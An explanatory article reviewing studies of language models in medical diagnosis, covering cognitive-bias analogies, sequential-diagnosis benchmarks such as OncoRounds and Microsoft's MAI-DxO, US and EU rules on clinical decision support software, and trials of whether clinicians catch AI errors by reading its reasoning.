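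Teaching the relevant medicine has worked even better. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria), 91 Brazilian residents compared diseases that resemble one another, with half studying causes of jaundice and half causes of chronic diarrhoea. After seeing a case of one disease, residents who hadn't studied that group of diseases were twice as likely as those who had to mistake a similar disease for the one they had just seen.

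In a small test, MamaBench instructed GPT-4o to analyse every clinical detail, match its diagnosis to the severity of the case, check contraindications first and state its conclusion decisively. The number of pairs with both cases right rose from 94 to 101, but the number with the original right and the changed case wrong went from 61 to 62. The instructions made GPT-4o slightly more accurate overall but did not reduce the failures that the benchmark was built to find. Telling a model to be decisive is also an odd remedy for bias, since UCSF recommends acknowledging uncertainty to counter anchoring.

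With a model, unlike with a doctor, a hospital can remove whatever triggers a bias. It can ask for a diagnosis without the referral letter, then ask again in a new session with the letter included, and have a doctor review any case where the two answers differ. *Same Illness, Different Voice* similarly concludes that the remedy may lie in what text reaches the model.

### A similar error or the same cause?

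In people, availability bias means judging a diagnosis likely because it comes easily to mind. Researchers who apply the term to a model are usually describing a pattern of errors, not an established cause. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 tended to diagnose pneumonia or embolism when shown chest images of rare conditions. The researchers called this availability bias and suggested that pneumonia and embolism cases are abundant in public training data, but they didn't test that explanation. GPT-5 may instead have missed the unusual feature and fallen back on a common disease.

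The label "availability bias" can even cover opposite mistakes. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates it with a model that diagnoses breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile lump, although a harmless fibroadenoma is far more common at her age. This model gives too little weight to how common each condition is, whereas GPT-5 leaned too heavily towards common conditions. Telling both to pay more attention to prevalence would help this model but harm GPT-5.

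Physicians and models may also behave similarly under similar conditions for different reasons. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that time pressure made both less consistent in ranking preventive measures. A hurried physician has less time to think, but for a model "time pressure" is presumably a line in the prompt, which may lead it to imitate how hurried people write or to produce a shorter answer.

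Researchers could test the training-data explanation by training copies of an open model on more or fewer cases of a disease and checking whether the errors follow. Without such evidence, naming a bias after what triggers it is safer. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) does this with "factor coverage bias", a model's tendency to judge that it can decide a case because it has a lot of relevant information, even when a decisive item is missing. The researchers tested for it with 1,080 pairs of cases based on clinical scoring systems, adding a relevant fact that didn't change whether the case could be decided. A hospital can act on such a finding, or on an 8-point loss of accuracy when a referral letter is wrong, without knowing whether anything in the model resembles a doctor's bias.

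## How does an AI gather information as a case unfolds?

In most tests of bias, the model receives a complete case description at the start. A doctor meeting a patient knows far less and has to decide what to find out. An evaluator can put a model in the same position by telling it only that a 58-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain, then answering whatever it asks. This produces a record of which questions the model asked, which tests it ordered and when it stopped to give a diagnosis.

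The evaluator can use this record without trusting the model's explanations. If the model never requested information about recent operations and nobody mentioned one, the knee surgery can't have influenced its diagnosis. But ordering a D-dimer doesn't prove that the result influenced the diagnosis, because the model may not have used it, or may order the test for every breathless patient. To find out whether the result mattered, the evaluator has to change it and run the case again.

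### Experts who asked fewer questions

Examiners in medicine began scoring this kind of record in the 1960s with patient management problems. The examinee read how a patient arrived, then chose from long lists of questions, examinations and tests. Each choice revealed its result. On some paper versions, the examinee rubbed off a coating to see it. A panel of doctors had decided beforehand which choices were useful, and much of the score depended on how many of the useful ones the examinee chose.

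This scoring rewarded thoroughness, so experts lost marks because they often gathered less information than beginners. Suppose the panel marks 20 choices as useful for the breathless woman. A student who works down the lists makes 18 of them and scores 90%. A lung specialist asks about recent surgery, checks for fever, looks at the chest X-ray and orders a CT scan. Those four choices lead her to the right diagnosis, but she scores 20%.

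Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka found another problem, which they reported in 1978 after studying how experienced physicians worked through simulated cases. The physicians formed a few hypotheses early and used them to decide what to ask next. But how well a physician did on one case poorly predicted how well the same physician did on the next. Educators call this case specificity. If scores on any two cases correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with n cases:

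reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, an exam needs 16 cases if the correlation between scores on different cases is 0.2, and 36 if it is 0.1. Language models may vary less from case to case than doctors do, but if they don't, a benchmark with 20 cases is barely large enough at the higher correlation and too small at the lower one.

Patient management problems took so long that an exam could include only a few. In the 1980s and 1990s, Georges Bordage, Gordon Page and others developed the key-features problem to replace them in Canada's licensing exam. It scores only the decisive steps of a case, where a mistake would change what happens to the patient. For the woman, these might be asking about recent surgery, ordering the scan, and checking her wound before giving an anticoagulant. Asking about hay fever earns no points, and a limit on the number of choices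 stops examinees from ordering everything. Since each case is short, an exam can include dozens. The method's weakness is that a panel has to pick the right steps and may overlook a good alternative approach.

### When a test is worth ordering

A panel can partly check its choice of decisive steps by calculating whether either result of a test would change what the doctor does. The calculation uses each result's likelihood ratio, which is how often the result occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without the disease. If a quick scan is positive in 72% of patients with a clot and in 12% of those without one, a positive result has a ratio of 72/12 = 6, and a negative result has a ratio of 28/88, or about 0.3.

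Suppose the woman's doctor puts the probability of embolism at 20%. Because the wound could bleed, the doctor will start an anticoagulant only if the probability rises above 40%. To apply a likelihood ratio, the doctor converts the probability to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. The numbers here are illustrative.

starting odds = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

positive scan: 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%

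negative scan: 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and 0.075 / 1.075 ≈ 7%

The two results fall on either side of 40%, so the scan decides whether she treats. Now suppose she orders a heart tracing instead, with ratios of 1.5 if it is abnormal and 0.8 if it is normal:

abnormal tracing: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 27%

normal tracing: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17%

A doctor may plan to withhold an anticoagulant whatever an electrocardiogram shows. The test may still be worth doing, because it could reveal a heart attack. An evaluator has to consider every diagnosis that is still plausible before calling a test useless.

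The value of a test also depends on when the doctor orders it. If she had started at 70%, a negative quick scan would have left the probability at 41%, and she would have treated the woman whatever the scan showed. Weak tests can add up. Three abnormal results with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise 20% to 46%, provided they are independent.

To score a model this way, a panel of physicians would estimate the probabilities at each point in the record, then count the requests that couldn't have changed the plan and the decisive requests the model never made. That takes a lot of the physicians' time. Benchmarks usually use simpler measures, such as the number of requests or their total price.

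### Final diagnoses and differentials

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 staged vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each vignette asks in turn for the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the management, along with some miscellaneous questions. The model must select every correct option from a list. The researchers ran each vignette three times and left optional reasoning settings off, so some of these models could probably have done better.

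According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper itself reports only that the failure rate for differentials "often" exceeded 80%, and it counts any answer that isn't fully correct as a failure.

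With so strict a standard, a model can fail most questions while getting most of each answer right. Suppose a differential question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

0.85^10 ≈ 0.20

so it fails 80% of the questions. A question about the final diagnosis, which usually has one right answer, gives the model far fewer chances to slip. On the study's other measure, average accuracy, differentials came out about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses. This is still a clear weakness, and it appeared in nearly every model, but it is much smaller than a comparison of 80% failure with 10% suggests.

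Rao and colleagues say the weakness arises because models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty. The study's failure rate can't establish this, because it counts a list with one diagnosis too many the same as a list with one too few. The study also included no clinicians, some of whom would surely fail to tick exactly the right boxes too.

The study introduces a composite score, PrIME-LLM, to reward models that do well at every stage. The researchers plot a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on five spokes, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. Each pair of neighbouring spokes forms a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies. If the accuracies are a, b, c, d and e, in order around the plot, the score is therefore

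(a×b + b×c + c×d + d×e + e×a) / 5

The composite score roughly squares a model's accuracy, so it spreads models out even when none of them is unbalanced. A model with 90% in everything scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. Average accuracies in the study ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Squaring those gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the published composite scores of 0.64 to 0.78. The composite also ranked the models in almost the same order as accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.98. Most of the wider spread comes from the formula, although Rao and colleagues take it as a sign that accuracy hides important differences.

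The score also depends on the order of the spokes, which has no medical meaning. A model that gets 50% in two areas and 100% in the other three scores 0.65 if the weak areas are next to each other and 0.60 if they aren't. The five separate accuracies are more useful to a hospital than the composite score.

The study has a more basic limit as a test of information gathering, because a model could choose the wrong tests and still receive the right results at the next stage. The same was true of the cases in ER-Reason. In practice, a doctor who doesn't suspect a clot won't order the scan, so they won't see its result.

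### When the model has to ask

In ClinDEF, a set of simulated consultations by Tang and colleagues, the information a model receives depends on its earlier requests. A program generates five sets of 300 new patients from a database of diseases and symptoms, so models can't have memorised the cases.

Besides accuracy, ClinDEF measures efficiency by the number of turns before a correct diagnosis, the positive and negative findings per turn, and the share of all findings that are positive. It treats a high share as a sign of precise questioning, but this measure can mislead when read alone because negative findings are also informative. Learning that the woman has no fever helps to rule out pneumonia. In the worked example, a negative scan lowered the probability of embolism from 20% to 7% and settled the decision about treatment. A model could also raise its share of positive findings by asking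 only about symptoms it already rates as likely, which is a form of confirmation bias.

OncoRounds, the July 2026 benchmark by Braitsch and colleagues, is a harder test. It has 20 invented cases of blood cancer, many in patients whose disease has returned or resisted treatment. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final round in which genetic and other detailed results become available. The model can request one item at a time, and in each round it must commit to a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

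The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Differentials were the weakest part for every model, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for diagnoses, although Braitsch and colleagues warn that differentials are also the hardest part to mark. GPT-5 Mini did the marking, which agreed well with that of the haematologist who wrote the cases (weighted kappa 0.80). Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models tended to score higher within the study, so current models can probably score above 68%.

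The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last. They averaged 1.8 requests in the last round, and several answered after one or two, without looking at genetic results that determine the treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

Experience with patient management problems is a reason to be cautious about this measure. It gives every item equal weight, as those old exams did, and no haematologist worked through the cases to show how much an expert would request. An expert who asked for one decisive genetic panel in the last round might also have obtained only a quarter of the information. A more informative measure would be how often each model requested the two or three results that the treatment depended on. The format may also explain part of the shortfall.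 About a third of all requests were invalid or asked for something not yet available, and the benchmark cancelled a case after too many wrong requests.

The correlation has a similar problem, because stronger models may both request more information and have more medical knowledge. A weak model might not improve much if it requested more. Braitsch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of knowledge. They could test this by giving the models all the last-round results, whether or not the models request them. A sharp rise in scores would show that the models could use the information but had failed to request it, while little change would mean that something else was limiting them.

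Some of the study's details suggest that knowledge matters too. In one case, models correctly changed the diagnosis from a bone-marrow disorder to acute myeloid leukaemia as the disease progressed, but lost credit because they didn't give the full subtype and risk category. They may not have requested the genetic results, or they may have had them but been unable to apply the classification.

This also complicates the study's evidence for anchoring. Models' last-round diagnoses were fully right 34% of the time when their first was wrong or only partly right, and 49% of the time when their first was right. Braitsch and colleagues say that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but their counts give 66% against 49%, about a third more. "Persisted" is also a loose description, because the correct answer often becomes more specific between the rounds. In one case, 26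 of 29 models that started with the right diagnosis ended without it, while in another none of 30 did. Such a large difference between cases is probably due more to how much extra detail the last round required than to anchoring.

### Good reasoning about too little information

OncoRounds also scored the models' reasoning traces. Seventeen of the 32 models provided full traces, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked 1,008 of these traces on an adapted version of R-IDEA, the 10-point rubric for clinical notes. The average score was 8.2, and 91% of the traces reached the 6-point threshold for high quality. Two of the three highest-scoring models were also Claude models. Their scores may be deserved, but the overlap is a reason to want humans to mark more than the 50 traces the researchers checked.

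The paper's abstract describes trace quality as "decorrelated from accuracy", but its results section reports a moderate positive correlation of 0.56 between models' average R-IDEA scores and their overall accuracy. With only 17 models, this estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The abstract may be referring to a difference in level, since the traces scored well while the answers were often wrong. But two sets of scores can differ in level and still correlate perfectly, as with the judge that marked every note two points too high. R-IDEA points and percentages of correct answers also aren't on a common scale, so an 8.2 can't usefully be called "higher" than 56%.

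A correlation between model averages also doesn't show a doctor how to interpret a single trace. She needs to know whether a given model's answers are right more often when their traces score higher. If all of a model's traces score 9, she can't use the scores to separate its good answers from its bad ones, however well it compares with other models. The researchers could test whether the scores are useful in this way by comparing each of the 1,008 scored traces with the marks for the same answer.

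Scoring the traces is likely to miss the main fault in OncoRounds, because R-IDEA gives credit for summarising and weighing the available findings. If a model requests a single result in the last round and reasons carefully about it, the trace can earn full marks even though the genetic panel that would have changed the treatment is missing. For most models, R-IDEA scores rose slightly between the first and last rounds while the number of requests fell, so an evaluator who read only the traces would have thought the reasoning was holding up or improving.

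The search for biases in the traces has the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.6 found an error in only 8.8% of them. The most common labels were stopping the search too early, anchoring and premature closure, which the paper calls the dominant failures. But so few traces were labelled with an error that these failures can't account for most of the wrong answers, unless many errors weren't visible in the traces.

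### Microsoft's orchestrator and the doctors it outscored

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a program that directs a language model through a case step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system decides what to ask about the patient's history, chooses tests based on what it learns, and keeps revising its hypotheses. *Science* published the peer-reviewed study of the system on 22 October 2026.

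*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes a system in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and the fifth checks the others' work for mistakes. After this debate, the system asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

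The benchmark uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the case. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what it is asked for. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to requests for tests that the published case didn't mention, which hinted that those tests weren't on the path to the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

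In the 2026 version, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians working alone reached it in 22%, or 36% when they could use textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison with physicians depends heavily on what they were allowed to use. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the preprint's 21 generalists had no access to search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They scored about 20%, which led to Microsoft's claim that the system was four times as accurate as doctors. Once physicians could look things up, the ratio fell to 2.3. They still couldn't consult specialists, as a generalist normally would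 about such a puzzling patient. The results suggest that MAI-DxO far outperformed a single doctor with reference books, but how it compares with a hospital team is unknown.

A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The preprint has dollar figures for an earlier version, and they help to separate what the orchestrator added from what the language model could already do:

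| | Accuracy (%) | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, economical | 79.9 | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate | 85.5 | $7,184 |
| Physicians without references | 20 | $2,963 |

The orchestrator cut the cost of o3's work-ups by 69% at nearly the same accuracy, and it raised accuracy by seven percentage points when the cost was nearly the same. Most of the lead over the physicians therefore came from o3, and the orchestrator helped mainly by ordering tests more selectively.

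The costs are rough estimates. Nori and colleagues charged $300 for a visit and took test prices from one American health system's 2023 list. A visit lasted until the next test order, so a system could ask 40 questions for the price of one. Price also serves as a proxy for a test's other drawbacks, including pain, radiation and delay, but a cheap biopsy can be a worse choice than an expensive scan.

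A short, inexpensive work-up could also result from memorisation. If a model had seen a published case in training, it might recognise the opening sentences and go straight to the confirming test, and the record would look like an expert's. The preprint held back the 56 newest cases partly to check for this, since many appeared after the models' training data ended. Researchers could also change a case so that a different diagnosis is correct, keep the opening sentences, and see whether the model still orders the test for the original disease.

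The difficult cases also can't show how often MAI-DxO would order unnecessary tests for ordinary patients. Doctors publish such cases because the patient had something unusual, so a system would usually be right to search hard for rare diseases. Most breathless patients in a clinic don't have a rare disease, and some don't need any test. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the same patients independently. EconoTimes reports that the company has not given a start date.

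## Can clinicians catch AI errors by reading its reasoning?

American law partly relies on clinicians to catch software's mistakes. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the advice itself. Its makers can sell it without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. The exemption makes sense only if clinicians often reject bad advice when they can see the reasons for it. Researchers can test whether they do by deliberately giving them bad advice.

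### Four conditions for the exemption

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and software has to meet all of them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing. A program that reads the woman's CT scan is a device, but one that reads the radiologist's written report may not be.
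- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for and which information it uses. They should also describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should flag anything missing or unexpected in the record.

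One of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails this condition. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the doctor can't see which parts of the record it used, whether they tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

A tool built on a large language model can also qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review, an official said at a March 2026 town hall transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Enabling that review may be difficult in practice. The guidance says it helps clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a model's written reasons can omit what drove its answer.

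The law also doesn't require evidence that clinicians' review works. At the town hall, the FDA had no specific advice on which usability tests would show that clinicians can review a tool's recommendations, though it may ask a company for such tests if it has doubts. A company can therefore claim the exemption without measuring how often clinicians notice a wrong recommendation.

### What changed in January 2026

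The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The agency changed how it applies the four conditions, but the conditions stayed the same because they are in the statute.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still says such software fails the third condition, which it reads as requiring a set of options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a diagnostic tool that names one disease when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

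That makes the clinician's review harder when it matters most. Suppose such a tool wrongly treats embolism as highly improbable in the woman who had the knee operation and reports only pneumonia. A ranked list would at least have reminded her doctor that embolism was possible.

The agency also moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, reasoning that a hurried clinician has no time to review anything. This matters because the new leniency covers only software that fails the third condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A tool that looks for signs of a heart attack in test reports counts as a device, so one that looks for embolism in an emergency department probably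 would too. But the town hall made clear that being used in acute care doesn't by itself determine whether a tool is a device.

The FDA bases this rule on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The only study it cites for the effect of urgency is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The revision also asks developers to avoid overloading clinicians and to start with the information that matters most to the decision.

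Regulation of generative AI remains largely unsettled. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't say which generative AI tools count as devices. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Hospitals and doctors' groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for these tools. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

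### European duties and American labels

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, rather than exempting software that a clinician can review. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, as software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually does.

Makers must design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output, and must supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and limitations. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

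The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. That right covers a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic devices.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 moves the date to 2 August 2028. The amendment sets 2 December 2027 for the separate list. A simpler rule, in effect since 2 August 2026, requires that people dealing with a chatbot be told it is an AI, unless that is obvious.

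The United States, meanwhile, is dropping its own disclosure rule. Hospitals generally buy health-record software that meets a federal certification standard. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for it, the data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performed.

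A rule called HTI-5, finalised in October 2026, removes this requirement. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the government scaled back much of its original plan but kept the removal of the AI labels. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, sets the effective date as 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

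The government cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That is a reasonable concern about a label with 31 entries. A label describes the tool in general, so a doctor can't use it to check whether a particular piece of advice is right. But she could learn from it that the developers never tested the tool on people recovering from surgery, which would be a reason to distrust its advice about such a patient.

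The FDA still recommends that developers who want the device exemption describe their data and test results to clinicians, but the certification program is ending its requirement to provide much the same information.

### Biased advice, with and without explanations

The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from AI errors came before language models were common in hospitals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

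Some of the AI advice was deliberately biased. One version tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the advice alone or with a heat map of the chest X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
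| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from biased advice was much larger than the benefit from standard advice. The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but it does rule out that these explanations largely solve the problem.

A heat map is also a poor explanation because it shows which part of an image the model used but not what the model inferred from it. A doctor who sees the lower left lung highlighted still doesn't know why the model chose pneumonia over heart failure. Written reasons could plausibly explain that choice better.

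### The case for written reasons

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability in medicine* (2024), Savage and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to work through cases as doctors do, for example by building a differential diagnosis or updating probabilities as findings arrive. GPT-4 could imitate these styles without becoming less accurate. Savage and colleagues argued that physicians could then read the rationale to judge whether an answer was likely to be right, since a faulty rationale would be a warning.

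The study didn't test whether physicians who read the rationales made better decisions. Reading rationales also helps physicians catch errors only if wrong answers tend to come with visibly wrong reasons. Suppose a model attributes the woman's symptoms to pneumonia because she has sharp chest pain and was recently in hospital. Both facts are true and fit pneumonia, but the model has left out the sudden onset, and a doctor will notice the omission only if already thinking about a clot.

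Later studies give reasons to doubt that clinicians can catch AI errors this way. In Ajmal and colleagues' study, physicians gave GPT-4o-mini's justifications fairly good ratings even when its diagnoses were wrong. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a second model caught far fewer planted errors when it read final responses, which are usually all a doctor sees, than when it read full reasoning traces.

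But the most direct test supports Savage. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2025), Spitzer and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images. The radiologists either worked without AI or saw a model's diagnosis alone, with a differential diagnosis, or with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw the differential. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

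### A better average can hide more missed errors

An average gain like this doesn't by itself show that readers caught more mistakes, because an explanation can also raise accuracy by persuading people to follow advice that is usually right.

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and doctors follow it 70% of the time whether or not it is right. For simplicity, assume that a doctor who rejects wrong advice finds the right diagnosis, and one who rejects right advice doesn't. Suppose a persuasive explanation then makes doctors follow the model 85% of the time, again whether or not it is right.

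without the explanation: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% correct

with the explanation: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15% = 71% correct

Accuracy rises by nine points, but doctors now catch 15% of the model's errors instead of 30%. If a trial reported only overall accuracy, this explanation would look like a success. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The AI explained its advice either by marking the suspicious area on the patient's image or by comparing the image with typical examples from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the comparison. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with the marked area and 26.1% with the comparison. Compared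 with showing past cases, marking the area made physicians more likely to accept good advice but no more likely to reject bad advice.

This was not a test of written reasoning, so it doesn't contradict Spitzer's result, but it shows why that result needs a careful reading. The most useful numbers from any such trial are how often readers rejected wrong advice when they saw the AI's reasoning and when they didn't.

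### Wrong advice from a language model

Qazi and colleagues measured the harm from a language model's errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed training in AI to two groups, and both diagnosed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

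Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large:

14.0 × 6/3 = 28 points

This assumes the other three cases were unaffected. If the errors also made physicians distrust the good advice, the loss on the flawed cases would be smaller.

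The trial shows that training in AI doesn't reliably protect physicians from its mistakes. It can't show what the written reasoning contributed, because both groups saw reasoning and differed in whether the advice was right. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse the flawed advice was than no advice. To measure the effect of the reasoning, a trial would need four groups, with right or wrong advice, each with and without the model's reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues' design is close to this, but it used heat maps instead of written reasoning.

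### What 37 physicians valued

Even without such a trial, it helps to know what physicians look for when they read a model's reasoning. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that audited "decorative" reasoning) collected analyses of nine cases from six language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and three physicians with different levels of expertise. For each case, every model and physician questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the principles of treatment.

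The team first interviewed 11 physicians about which qualities mattered to them. They settled on seven, including the logic of the questioning, the accuracy of the diagnosis, the soundness of the reasoning and whether the treatment was appropriate. Another 37 physicians then scored the analyses on these qualities and ranked the nine analyses of each case from best to worst.

Ratings of diagnostic accuracy and of reasoning were closely correlated (0.76). This may be because good reasoning tends to produce correct diagnoses, but a halo effect may also contribute, as in Ajmal and colleagues' study. One interviewee said that if the diagnosis is wrong, "even the clearest inquiry logic won't help". That is a sensible way to grade a colleague when you know the answer, but a doctor on a ward has to use the reasoning to judge whether the diagnosis is right.

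Xu and colleagues also combined the ratings into a score for how capable each model seemed and compared it with the models' results on medical benchmarks. Models with higher benchmark results seemed more capable, but the differences in perceived capability were smaller among the top models. Physicians may be unable to tell two strong models apart, or the extra benchmark points may not matter much in practice. With only six models, the shape of the relationship is uncertain.

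The study measured physicians' opinions of the models, not whether the physicians would have acted on a wrong diagnosis. The team also edited the analyses into a uniform style before anyone rated them. This was fairer to the human physicians, but it removed some of the polish that could make a model's bad advice persuasive.

### Reasons a doctor can check

Some reasons are much easier to verify than others. A doctor can check a high D-dimer in seconds if the model links to the laboratory result. If it writes only that "the overall picture strongly suggests a pulmonary embolism", she has nothing to look up.

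Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations must let people verify an AI's answer in order to help them make better decisions than they or the AI would alone. They say most explanations don't. This would explain why heat maps have only a weak effect, since a highlighted lung doesn't help a doctor confirm that the patient has pneumonia.

Experiments outside medicine suggest that explanations can help people catch AI errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance, or acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. But anyone can check a maze route by tracing it, whereas a doctor often can't confirm a diagnosis until days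 later.

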